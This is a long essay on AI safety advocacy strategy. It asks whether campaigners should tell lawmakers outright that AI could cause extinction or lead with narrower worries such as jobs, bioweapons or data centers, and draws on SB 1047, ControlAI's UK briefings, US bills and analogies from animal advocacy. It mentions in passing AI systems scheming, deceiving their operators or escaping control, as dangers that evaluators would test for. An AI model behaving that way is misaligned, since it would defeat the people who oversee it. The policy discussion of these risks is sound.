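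Soares's main anecdote is about a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI would start improving itself and end in "superintelligence wiping us completely off the map." The official thought this could begin in as little as three years.

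Soares uses "courage" to describe the content of what people say, not their tone. An advocate can tell a senator he doesn't have to agree, offer to explain her reasons whenever he likes, and meanwhile work with him where their interests overlap. Soares objects when someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger says only that everyone can agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons. He also objects when people who think the danger is large tell politicians to worry "even if" the chance is tiny.

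Soares's other evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares admits that most elected officials declined to comment, and that none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private were willing to do so in public yet.

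That last detail supports the people Soares is arguing against, because the argument from acceptable opinion predicts that a politician would agree over dinner but stay silent in public. Soares has some evidence that politicians will keep talking after someone mentions extinction, but less evidence that they will act on the risk in public.

### Two readings of SB 1047

Soares's longest example is SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. Soares says it more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, but it went a little further than that. Under the final version, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Legislators had already weakened the bill, partly by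 removing a proposed state agency to oversee the companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

Supporters presented the bill as a sensible precaution against catastrophes, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Soares had advised friends who helped draft it to say outright that AI threatens humanity with extinction, and to write rules strong enough to prevent it. He thought the text alluded to that threat only faintly, if at all.

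Soares thinks politicians noticed that people who believed everyone was about to die would hardly ask for annual paperwork. In his view, they assumed the real motive was regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation to shut out competitors. He quotes J.D. Vance, who said regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents," and Senator Ted Cruz, who said it would set the United States behind China.

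A friend of Soares's who helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson. The friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have passed if the drafters had watered it down a little more.

Soares concedes that the evidence fits both his view and the friend's. The veto could have happened because the bill asked for too much, as the friend would expect, or because its supporters explained too little, as Soares would. But the remarks Soares quotes from Vance and Cruz give his side little support, because neither man had a vote on a California bill and both were talking about regulating AI in general. Cruz's worry about China would be a stronger objection to a stricter bill unless he had come to believe in the danger, and Soares and the friend disagree about whether plain speech would have convinced him.

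A third explanation is lobbying rather than wording. In a British debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), a member said that four in five Americans had supported a California bill, apparently SB 1047, but that "intense lobbying killed that Bill." Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety research group Redwood Research, wrote in the comments on Soares's essay that AI companies and investors had lobbied against the bill and probably persuaded Newsom. He could not see who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger.

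Soares replied that he had no firm view on whether a franker bill would have been more likely to pass. He recalled telling the drafters at the time that it would be less likely to pass, though he warned that this might be hindsight. He argued that it would have improved the conversation and done more good if it had passed. He suspected that SB 1047 had instead led politicians to believe that nobody serious talks about AI killing everyone and that annual reports would more or less solve the problem.

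Soares and his critics agree more than his essay suggests. They largely accept that naming extinction could have lost this bill votes, but they disagree about whether those votes were worth keeping. Shlegeris thinks SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover on its merits, while Soares rates its overall effect as between neutral and quite bad.

In 2025, the friend told Soares that the endorsements coming in for the book were "slightly breaking" their picture of what Washington would accept. But the friend was still unsure about SB 1047, since an approach that works in 2025 might have failed in 2023.

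Other commenters questioned how far the advice extends. Shlegeris agreed that advocates shouldn't sound ashamed, but thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the listener finds it contentious. The listener may feel that the speaker takes him for an idiot, and keep his real objections to himself. Another commenter argued that someone who puts the risk at about 25% could not honestly announce that AI development "should stop" without saying how, because some ways of stopping it would make things worse. An advocate with that view may sound timid to Soares even though she is stating exactly what she believes.

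### Briefings in Britain

ControlAI tried telling lawmakers directly about extinction, following a plan that Gabe Alfour designed. According to Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, many experts had warned against raising extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation with politicians, and some recommended "current issues" instead. In December 2024, with no contacts in Parliament, the group began cold-emailing British lawmakers, offering each a briefing and asking them to sign a statement.

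*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the first months, in which García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, briefed more than 70 members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures by mid-May 2025. About 80 to 85% of those she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, and one staff member told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. People had told the group that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded, but one in three did.

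She showed lawmakers the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, along with the names of the scientists and company heads who had signed it, so that they didn't have to take her word for the danger. She then explained why the signers were worried. If a lawmaker suspected the executives of hype, she pointed to Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak freely, and to employees willing to forfeit millions in equity. She kept about 80% of her pitch fixed and used the rest to try new examples. This was informal message testing, meant to find ways to explain ControlAI's actual reason rather than a different reason to give.

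The number of supporters kept rising. The latest row below comes from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author.

| Date | Briefings | Lawmakers who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | More than 70 lawmakers | About 1 in 3 of those briefed |
| February 2026 | More than 150 lawmakers | 112 |
| May 5, 2026 | More than 160 meetings | 125 |

lgonza puts the success rate of meetings at 48.5%, excluding people who signed without a meeting or before theirs started. At that rate, 160 meetings would have produced about 78 of the 125 signatures, so more than 40 may have come another way, such as by email. Dividing 125 by 160 would therefore overstate the success rate, at 78%. The 48.5% rate is still well above the early one in three. The pitch may have improved, the subject may have become more familiar, or lawmakers may have felt safer signing after a hundred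 others had.

Alfour says the approach succeeded because most lawmakers had never heard of the danger. He writes that persuading them was the easiest step, and that the hard part was getting their attention and informing them. If he is right, the experts misjudged the window because they assumed politicians had considered the idea and rejected it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a tech founder, also grants that ControlAI's approach worked with parliamentarians, but advises against using it with the general public.

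### What followed from the signatures

In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence. In the first, a peer urged the government to recognize publicly that superintelligence "poses an extinction threat to humanity" and to prevent its development in Britain (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests that it could also give superintelligence its first legal definition if Parliament passed it.

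Sobel went further on September 8 with a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, ControlAI wrote the bill, which would create new criminal offenses and require the government to seek a global ban. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

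*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government refused to support a ban but was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. At the end of November, two years of briefings had produced debates and proposals but no law, and the cybersecurity bill was still open to amendment.

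However, the range of acceptable opinion has moved. On November 30, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself in ways people could not be sure of controlling. He called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control, and promised to put AI safety first when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. He spoke of losing control rather than extinction, but losing control is what Ruth fears, and he raised it without first talking about jobs or chatbots.

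ControlAI can claim only part of the credit. Self (2026) reports in *Burnham* that the prime minister had just met the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that AI tools had enabled a recent cyberattack on a government department. Britain's AI Security Institute had also written to tell him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Jacob Coxon's resignation had already put the danger in the headlines. Shlegeris had argued in 2025 that opinion in Washington shifted almost entirely because AI became more capable. Soares partly agreed but gave more credit to people who had briefed politicians bluntly for years. Burnham's speech is compatible with either view.

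### What it costs to sign

ControlAI asks lawmakers to sign a statement that is milder than its own view. In the text in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, extinction comes up in only one sentence, which reports the indisputable fact that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI executives have called the risk a global priority. The next two sentences praise specialized AI and warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security." The last asks the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation" of the most powerful systems.

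Labour had made that promise in its 2024 election manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking her own party to keep its word. She doesn't have to say herself that AI could kill everyone, and she can tell a skeptical constituent that she was only quoting experts. The signatures show that lawmakers will sign a statement that uses the word "extinction," which is more than the experts predicted, but they are weaker evidence that lawmakers will defend the idea themselves.

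Many signers also have little to lose, because they sit in the House of Lords and never face an election. lgonza counts 93 of the 125 signers at Westminster, split almost evenly between the two houses, so about 46 are MPs, or 7% of the 650 in the House of Commons.

One commenter on Alfour's essay looked up five of the MPs who had signed by February. He found a speech on superintelligence by one of them, Ben Lake. For the other four, he found either nothing on AI or remarks about deepfakes, sexualized images and data centers' effect on the climate. He also pointed out that 33 MPs had signed an unrelated motion on AI, nearly as many as the 35 he counted on ControlAI's list. Five names are too few to judge the whole list by, and the bill and the letter came seven months later. Another commenter wrote that information may be enough to get a vague statement signed, but that a law that stops people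 from making a lot of money requires legislators who really share the underlying view.

About half of the lawmakers who heard a briefing did not sign afterward, and they matter most to the argument from acceptable opinion. Some may have been busy or cautious about signing anything. Others may have decided that ControlAI was not serious and that they could ignore its future proposals. If Ruth briefed 100 lawmakers and 48 signed, she might never learn that 20 of the others had stopped reading her emails. García Martínez notes that parliamentarians rarely tell a visitor that the meeting wasted their time, so she counts signatures and introductions instead of compliments.

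lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate bill, won over 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year, while ControlAI's pace was about 94 a year with some three staff briefing British lawmakers. The authors belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped found, and they disclose this and say that they gave ControlAI the chance to comment on their draft. Even if the comparison is fair, it shows that the team recruited quickly, not that extinction was the reason. The same three people might have collected 60 signatures with a statement on bioweapons, or 200.

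The figures on access are just as hard to interpret. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza counts at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies, compared with about one for ControlAI. A new group with three lobbyists would seldom meet ministers whatever it talked about, so a cautious adviser could not safely blame the gap on ControlAI's talk of extinction.

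### Open talk in Washington

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares leads, had decided to speak plainly a year before his essay. In its communications strategy of May 2024, it set the goal of persuading the major powers to halt frontier AI development worldwide, and said it expected humanity to be destroyed otherwise. Soares says he had been meeting congressional staff since the summer of 2023, and that their response was a large part of why he proposed the book to Yudkowsky.

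MIRI demanded a halt, but its governance team also welcomed a more limited bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. The bill, from a Republican and a Democratic senator, would make developers disclose information about their most advanced systems to the government before deployment. That requirement is modest, much like SB 1047's, but the bill also directs evaluators to look for loss of control and scheming, and to judge whether a system could reach superintelligence. Ruth could likewise support accident reports, tell the senator why, and admit that she would like much more.

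Other bills in Congress differ in how openly they name the danger. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity," and would punish people who build it with up to 20 years in prison. Out-Law expected the bill to make no progress in a Republican Congress. The AI Kill Switch Act has a Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran. The office of its Democratic sponsor, Rep. Ted Lieu, announced the bill in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), which refers to "catastrophic harm."

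This seems to support narrower language, but the two bills also demand very different things, and a Republican might reject a ban however its sponsors described it. Lieu's example also weakens the case for caution, because he found a Republican partner despite having signed a statement on extinction from AI. According to lgonza, he was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed one when ControlAI began its campaign.

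Some members of Congress now bring up extinction themselves. At a subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026, members raised sensitive government data in chatbots and AI-made pornography before the discussion "took a turn toward the existential" (Office of Rep. Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). An advocate who talked only about bioweapons at that meeting might have been more timid than the politicians.

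Accounts of the Washington staff who prefer narrower arguments come mainly from their critics in this dispute. Soares doesn't name his friend or the dinner guests, and Alfour doesn't name the experts who warned him. A commenter told Alfour that he couldn't judge the experts' advice without knowing what it was. If they had recommended better testing of AI systems over an immediate moratorium, 112 signatures would not prove them wrong. Some people in Washington also talk about bioweapons because they fear them. Soares considers this defense and says he would bet they are choosing issues they expect to succeed, but his bet is not evidence about any particular person's motives.

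### A trial with lawmakers

Advocates could test the claim by randomly assigning lawmakers to one of two briefings. The same people would give both, at the same length, and end with the same two requests, for a license and for accident reports. One version would open with loss of control and the other with bioweapons or cyberattacks. If both versions mentioned every danger and differed only in the order, nobody would have to hide an actual reason. To test the effect of leaving out extinction entirely, the organizers could recruit biosecurity specialists who care most about pandemics, though the speakers would then differ as well as the content.

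Such experiments are possible. In a study published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a group that requested meetings with 191 congressional offices. The group told a random selection of the offices that the people attending were campaign donors, and senior officials in those offices were three to four times as likely to attend.

Ruth's trial would need to be larger. ControlAI's signing rate was 33% early on and 48.5% later. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that large, she would need about 154 lawmakers for each version. In total, that is about twice as many briefings as ControlAI had given in Britain by May 2026. If the true rates were 45% and 50%, she would need about 1,560 lawmakers for each version. Congress has only 535 voting members, but the state legislatures have more than 7,000. Colleagues also talk to each other,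 so she might have to use the same version for everyone in a legislature, which would require even more briefings.

To settle the matter, the organizers would need to record not only signatures but also which lawmakers agreed to a second meeting, sponsored a bill and voted for it over the following year or two, including those who declined at first. Six months later, they could also have an allied group that never mentions extinction ask every office for a meeting about accident reports. If the offices that had heard about extinction turned that group away more often than the others did, the cautious advisers would be right that such talk harms allies.

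## What persuaded people go on to support

Suppose the union branch votes to act after Ruth's speech about layoffs. Its members want severance pay, a retraining fund and a rule that employers must negotiate before replacing anyone with software. Nobody proposes licensing the most powerful AI models, because nothing in the speech explains why a license would help. People who accept an argument about a danger usually also take from it an idea of how to remove that danger. An advocate who leads with a substitute argument has to hope that her audience's remedy also works against the danger she fears, or that they will accept her remedy as well.

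### Five worries and their remedies

| Worry | Natural remedy | Effect on the risk of losing control | When it could raise that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Retraining, unemployment insurance, taxes on AI profits | Little | The government comes to depend on AI revenue |
| Children | Age limits, parental controls, lawsuits | Little | Congress trades child protection for an end to state AI laws |
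| China | Chip export controls | May lower it by leaving fewer competitors | The leading companies use their advantage to go faster |
| China | Faster American development | Raises it | Always, by leaving less time for testing |
| China | A treaty | Lowers it if countries can check compliance | Some countries secretly keep going |
| Bioweapons | Testing before release, limits on open models | Lowers it somewhat | Companies use untested models internally |
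| Data centers | Local bans, rules on power, water and noise | Very little | Building moves to places with weaker oversight |

Most help for displaced workers wouldn't change how companies build AI. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, for example, policy advocate Nat Purser recommends expanding unemployment insurance and supporting skilled trades. Another proposal is to give the government shares in AI companies. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects this to backfire, according to ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*. Ruth would have her own reason to worry, since the government would then lose money whenever it slowed the companies down. But a law requiring a person to approve loans or medical treatment would protect jobs and also address her fear, because people would be slower to hand over decisions that nobody could later take back.

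Child protection rules usually govern who may use a chatbot and what it may say to them, not what a company does with a model before releasing it. Leading the Future has called for both child protection and a national law that overrides state AI laws. A bill that did both might satisfy a worried parent but leave Ruth worse off.

A senator who accepts the China argument may withhold chips from China, or help American companies build faster. The Washington Examiner, in *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good*, cited China's progress as a reason not to stop building data centers. Chip controls could help Ruth if they gave American companies a longer lead and the companies used some of it to work on safety. Purser adds that American influence over the supply of advanced chips could support international coordination, but that long-lasting controls push China to make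 its own chips.

To support a treaty, the senator would also need to believe that a Chinese company could lose control of its AI as easily as an American one and that Americans would suffer either way. Most of the conservative men in Engagious' groups who worried about China favored a binding agreement, but they had just heard a script in which AI threatened humanity. Ruth can therefore use China to argue for a treaty, but she would probably have to tell the senator her actual reason too.

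The bioweapons argument supports remedies closest to Ruth's. Officials who can test a model for dangerous biology before release could also test whether it deceives its operators, and a limit on open models would keep people from copying models with either danger. But screening synthetic DNA orders for pieces of dangerous viruses makes an attack harder and does nothing to keep AI under control. Rules that apply only at release may also encourage companies to keep their strongest models for internal use. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) warns that such rules can look like a victory for safety but turn out to be counterproductive.

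### What a data center ban leads to

This is easiest to observe with data centers, because people have already acted on the worry. On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order creating the first statewide moratorium on large data centers, which blocks new ones for up to a year (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). She cited concerns about utility bills, water and noise (King, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, 2026). Denver's mayor had announced a pause in February so that officials could review land, energy and water use, zoning and electricity rates (Gizmodo, *Denver announces data center moratorium as opposition picks up steam*).

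These pauses tend to end once the complaints behind them are addressed. The law firm WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* explains that many places lift a moratorium once they have permanent rules on siting, noise, water use and distance from neighbors. Developers who meet those rules can then build. Someone who objected to the noise gets what they wanted, but the data center can still be used to train a model that nobody knows how to control.

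Stopping construction in one place may also just move it elsewhere. Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, and Purser notes that building in the region continued, with Microsoft, Google and Amazon committing billions of dollars across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. This is a reason to doubt that a local ban slows AI much, though it doesn't show that the pause had no effect, since some of those projects might have gone ahead anyway. Another reason for doubt is the estimate that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI developers by only hours.

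Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to connect the popular idea of halting data centers to the larger fear about AI. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt AI data centers nationwide until laws ensure that AI is safe, that workers share in its gains and that it doesn't raise electricity prices. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards, according to the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* reports that the bill covers sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, as well as sites that develop or run AI at scale.

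Sanders is open about his fears. When he welcomed Denver's decision in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, he began with land, water and electricity, then said they were not the only concerns. A month later, the first sentence of his bill's announcement gave the safety of humanity as the bill's purpose. Purser considers his concern sincere, but objects that he treated Denver's ordinary dispute over land and electricity as support for AI safety. She also calls the bill a "progressive policy grab bag" and argues that having so many aims makes Congress less likely to achieve any of them.

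Some politicians have accepted the ban on data center construction without accepting the reason Sanders gives for it. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Axios asked possible presidential candidates about his call to halt the technology itself. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her work on the data center bill and declined to comment on halting AI. Representative Ro Khanna said he supported a pause on construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. Declining to comment doesn't amount to opposition, and Ocasio-Cortez herself had spoken in March of "existential harm." But if supporting limits on construction led people to share the larger worry about AI, these two would be among the most likely to show it.

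There is also evidence that the worry spreads. In *The year tech started losing*, the political reporter David Weigel (2026) writes that the backlash against data centers has turned politicians of both parties into AI skeptics. As an example of where the backlash went next, he cites anger at Flock, a company whose cameras use AI to read license plates. This spillover leads toward limits on surveillance rather than Ruth's license.

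Campaigners with other worries about AI have the same problem. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) fear that the focus on data centers distracts people from the wealth and political influence of AI companies. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the companies are the source of every kind of harm, so people with different fears can fight them together. This solves the problem for remedies that weaken or constrain the companies, but not for a rule about noise, which does neither.

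### The hope of spillover

Trippenbach and colleagues make the most careful case that remedies are likely to address more than the worry that prompted them. They start with teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Public anger over these deaths makes politicians want to act. To prevent more deaths, they might require companies to test their systems before release, submit to independent audits, pay for harm they cause, publish information and protect employees who report dangers. Regulators would then have staff, legal powers and experience that they could also use against a catastrophe.

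The paper cites environmental policy as a precedent, in which separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting agenda. It offers the analogy as a heuristic, not a prediction. It also warns that campaigns may stall at age limits, parental controls, content warnings or symbolic bans, which calm the public without giving regulators wider power. To avoid that, campaigners have to keep presenting each harm as evidence that AI needs general rules, even after they win the first law.

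How far such a law reaches depends on its wording. Suppose one bill requires companies to test "any chatbot offered to minors" for encouragement of self-harm. An inspector could not use it to examine a model that a company runs only for its own researchers. Suppose another bill requires companies to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for "serious dangers to human life." An inspector could use this one to examine that internal model, and could later add tests for deception or escape. A grieving parent might support either bill, but an advocate who fears loss of control needs the second.

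### Which laws came from which concern

Several measures that California and New York adopted in 2025 and 2026 allow a rough test. Frontier models here are the most powerful AI models, usually defined by the computing power used to train them.

| Measure | Main concern | Main provisions | Aimed at frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law, in force November 2025 | Suicide | Plans for responding to suicidal users, reminders that the chatbot isn't human | No |
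| California's SB 243, signed October 2025 | Suicide and children | Similar rules, extra protection for minors, a right to sue | No |
| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | Catastrophe | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Catastrophe | Published safety plans, incident reports | Yes |
| New York's data center order, July 2026 | Bills, water and noise | A pause on new sites | No |

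The provisions on frontier models came from bills about catastrophe. Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after the veto of his earlier bill, SB 1047. The dangers SB 53 requires companies to plan for include a model evading its developer's control. The chatbot laws include some of the measures Trippenbach and colleagues hoped for, such as a right to sue, but only for companion chatbots. A frontier developer may have to follow these laws when it offers its model as a companion, but they don't require the developer to check whether it can control the model.

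Five measures from two states are a small sample and a weak test of the proposal. The paper appeared in November 2025, after three of the five had been signed, and it predicts spillover only if campaigners work for it. Public anger about children may also have helped SB 53 pass, even though the bill's text shows no sign of it. Trippenbach and colleagues show that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about suicides appeared in late August 2025. Newsom signed the bill a month later, but Wiener had introduced it months before those stories, so they can't explain why it was written.

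The clearest case of spillover is the defeat of a measure Congress considered in the summer of 2025, which would have discouraged or blocked states from regulating AI. Leicht recounts how Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn voiced popular opposition, and 99 senators voted to remove the measure. Blackburn's concerns included children and musicians, but by helping to defeat it she also protected the states' freedom to pass laws such as SB 53. Leicht later pointed out that this success may be hard to repeat, because people with different worries can easily agree to stop a bill, but to pass one they have to agree on what it should say.

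### Leicht's case against a movement

That difficulty is central to Leicht's argument that safety advocates shouldn't try to build a popular movement. He thinks that complicated arguments about loss of control will not attract enough people, so organizers would have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment, inequality and technology companies. Most members would then have joined for other reasons. He expects some of those concerns to take over, because they are easier to explain and have more supporters.

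He also thinks AI safety lacks a demand that a movement could keep for long, because experts change their minds about which policies would help as the technology changes. A movement that had formed around pausing at the level of GPT-4, or around limiting training to 10²⁵ computing operations, would now have an unworkable demand, and its members might regard any change as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people died on the roads, but there is no comparable measure of how close humanity has come to losing control of AI.

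Leicht recommends narrower groups that speak for people with a particular concern, such as workers, artists or the young. His model is Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse images. Such groups also lead with near-term harms, but the reasons they give are their members' actual reasons, and nobody expects them to secure a treaty on superintelligence.

In spring 2026, Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* applied the argument to proposals for a pause. If people worried about jobs, wealth or the environment joined those worried about extinction to pass one, he argued, the people worried about extinction would have the least power when Congress settled the details. They might get a halt to American data centers without limits on what companies do internally, or without an international treaty. Legislators would want a victory before the next election and would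 leave the treaty for later. Investment and talent would move abroad, where American voters could no longer influence how companies developed AI. He concluded that a partial pause could be worse than none for someone who fears losing control of AI.

*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is unlikely because safety advocates would have to be strong enough to make a pause popular but too weak to affect its terms. According to the reply, national security officials would resist a pause that bound only America, and the president would veto it or negotiate an international one. It also says that some people who fear extinction would welcome a ban on data centers for the delay alone.

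Leicht replied in the comments that the balance isn't so unlikely, because a small group can easily be strong enough to attach its name to a movement but too weak to make that movement accept a demand that requires sacrifice. He thought the hoped-for intervention by security officials was less likely, since they would have to be able to delay a popular law but unwilling or unable to kill it. Another commenter pointed out that the Sanders bill contains export controls, one of the provisions Leicht expected a coalition to drop. This is weak evidence against him, because his prediction was about what would survive negotiation, and the bill hasn't been negotiated.

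Others think Leicht underestimates the downside of staying out. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who says Congress will act on AI anyway and the organized groups that show up will decide how. John Sherman, whose nonprofit warns ordinary people about existential risk, says openly that extinction is his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination." If Leicht is right, many of the people Sherman reaches through other issues won't go on to support efforts to prevent extinction.

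PauseAI US tries to prevent this by accepting members based on the remedy they support. Its organizing director, Felix de Simone, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the group welcomes people with any worry about AI, as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. A truck driver who is worried about losing his job can join and call for the same pause as someone who fears extinction. But if a company guaranteed the driver's wages for life, he would lose his reason to march, while the other member would still have one.

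Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Leicht that advocates should avoid a movement narrowly about AI safety, but they think a broader one is necessary because politicians won't otherwise resist the industry. They and Leicht disagree about how much a minority can steer its coalition. So far the evidence favors Leicht on legislation that has passed, though the minority has written its fears into bills.

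Opponents may also associate the safety argument with its allies. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* warns that weak environmental claims and left-wing populism could provoke a backlash that makes more important laws harder to pass. A reader of Purser's article saw the same alliance as an opportunity, because people worried about the environment may listen to warnings about AI from someone who takes their concern seriously.

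### Less beef, more chicken

Animal advocates have had longer to study what happens when people accept an argument that isn't the advocate's own reason. An advocate who wants to spare animals may tell people that meat harms the climate, because more of them care about that. Beef is the worst common meat for the climate. In *Reducing food's environmental impacts through producers and consumers*, Poore and Nemecek (2018) estimated that beef from herds raised for meat causes about 50 kilograms of greenhouse gas emissions per 100 grams of protein, compared with about 6 for poultry, so replacing beef with chicken is a sensible response to the climate argument.

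But replacing beef with chicken is worse for animals. A steer gives very roughly 250 kilograms of meat and a chicken about 2. Someone who replaces 25 kilograms of beef a year with chicken spares a tenth of a steer and eats about twelve more chickens, which usually live in worse conditions. Health arguments against red meat can lead to the same substitution.

In *Do carbon footprint labels promote climatarian diets?*, Lohmann and colleagues (2022) put carbon labels on meals in university cafeterias and recorded more than 80,000 choices. The labels made people about 2.7 percentage points less likely to choose a high-carbon meal. Diners moved mostly to meals with medium emissions, while the share choosing low-carbon meals did not change on average. This looks like the switch to chicken that animal advocates fear, since chicken often falls in the medium group, but the researchers were measuring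 carbon, and that group also contained other dishes.

Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante (2020) found a more encouraging result in *Eating to save the planet*. They randomly assigned college students to hear a talk about meat's effects on the climate and health, then tracked what they bought. The chance that a student bought a meal with meat fell by 4.6 percentage points, and the chance of a plant-based meal rose by 4.2, so most of the students who gave up a meat meal seem to have chosen plants. Some may still have replaced beef with chicken, which these figures would not show.

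The difference may have arisen because the talk dealt with meat in general, while the labels scored each dish. If so, an advocate can influence which remedy people support by naming one along with the worry. Ruth could end her speech about layoffs by asking for the license and explaining how it would protect jobs. But a diner can only choose from the menu, while a union or a legislature can propose other remedies. If a retraining fund would protect jobs better, somebody will eventually suggest it.

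### Recruits and their work

Someone persuaded by an argument that isn't the recruiter's own reason may spend years on what is, by her own standards, the wrong problem. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, illustrated this with an imagined conversation. Alice tells Bob that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of what people can, will probably arrive this century and have enormous effects. Bob agrees that this matters, thinking of discrimination and the use of AI in war. Alice then tells him to work on training AI with human feedback so that it doesn't pursue goals its designers never intended, and he does.

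Shah felt that Alice had tricked Bob into this work rather than convinced him to do it. Given what persuaded him, Bob should probably have campaigned against military AI. Alice's claim that AI will be important was true, but it only gave Bob a reason to care, not a reason to work on one problem over another. She presented her own choice of problem as though it followed from that claim.

The person Shah was replying to agreed that someone convinced by a specific danger should work on that danger. But he thought a general argument was a fair introduction if the newcomer then thought carefully about what might go wrong and how to prevent it. On that view, Alice's mistake was to skip this step. After hearing why she fears unintended goals, Bob might still have ended up training AI with human feedback, or he might have found a reason to think her wrong.

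The student whom Ruth recruits faces the same choice. If she worries mainly about bioweapons, she might do more good developing vaccines or improving the screening of DNA orders than studying whether an AI system hides its intentions. If Ruth steers her into studying AI systems without explaining loss of control, the student can't judge whether her work is succeeding. She may choose experiments that reduce the danger she knows about and neglect the one Ruth hired her to work on. Before the student changes her degree, Ruth can ask her what she would work on if nobody gave her any suggestions.

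## How much a selected argument should convince a listener

Ruth tells the senator that companies are already replacing workers with AI, and every figure she gives him is correct. He should still be less convinced than if he had come across the same facts by chance, because she wrote 18 drafts of the speech and is giving him the one that tested best.

### Three heads out of ten

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses a biased coin to show that the same true report can support opposite conclusions, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker had decided in advance to report those three flips whatever they showed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favors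 heads, and together they make the odds 8 to 1. But if the speaker's rule was to report every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favors tails.

Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line*, from the same month, describes two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A clever arguer works for whichever owner bids more. He writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with true signs that favor box B, such as a blue stamp that is more common on boxes with diamonds. His conclusion is evidence only of which owner bid more. A curious inquirer first lists the signs on both boxes, then writes down her estimate, say an 85% chance that box B has the diamond. Her estimate is evidence about the diamond because different signs would have led her to a different number.

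Ruth resembles both the inquirer and the arguer. She may have decided she wanted the license by weighing what she knew about controlling AI, as the inquirer would. But she wrote the speech about layoffs as the arguer would, and nothing she could have learned about jobs would have changed its conclusion.

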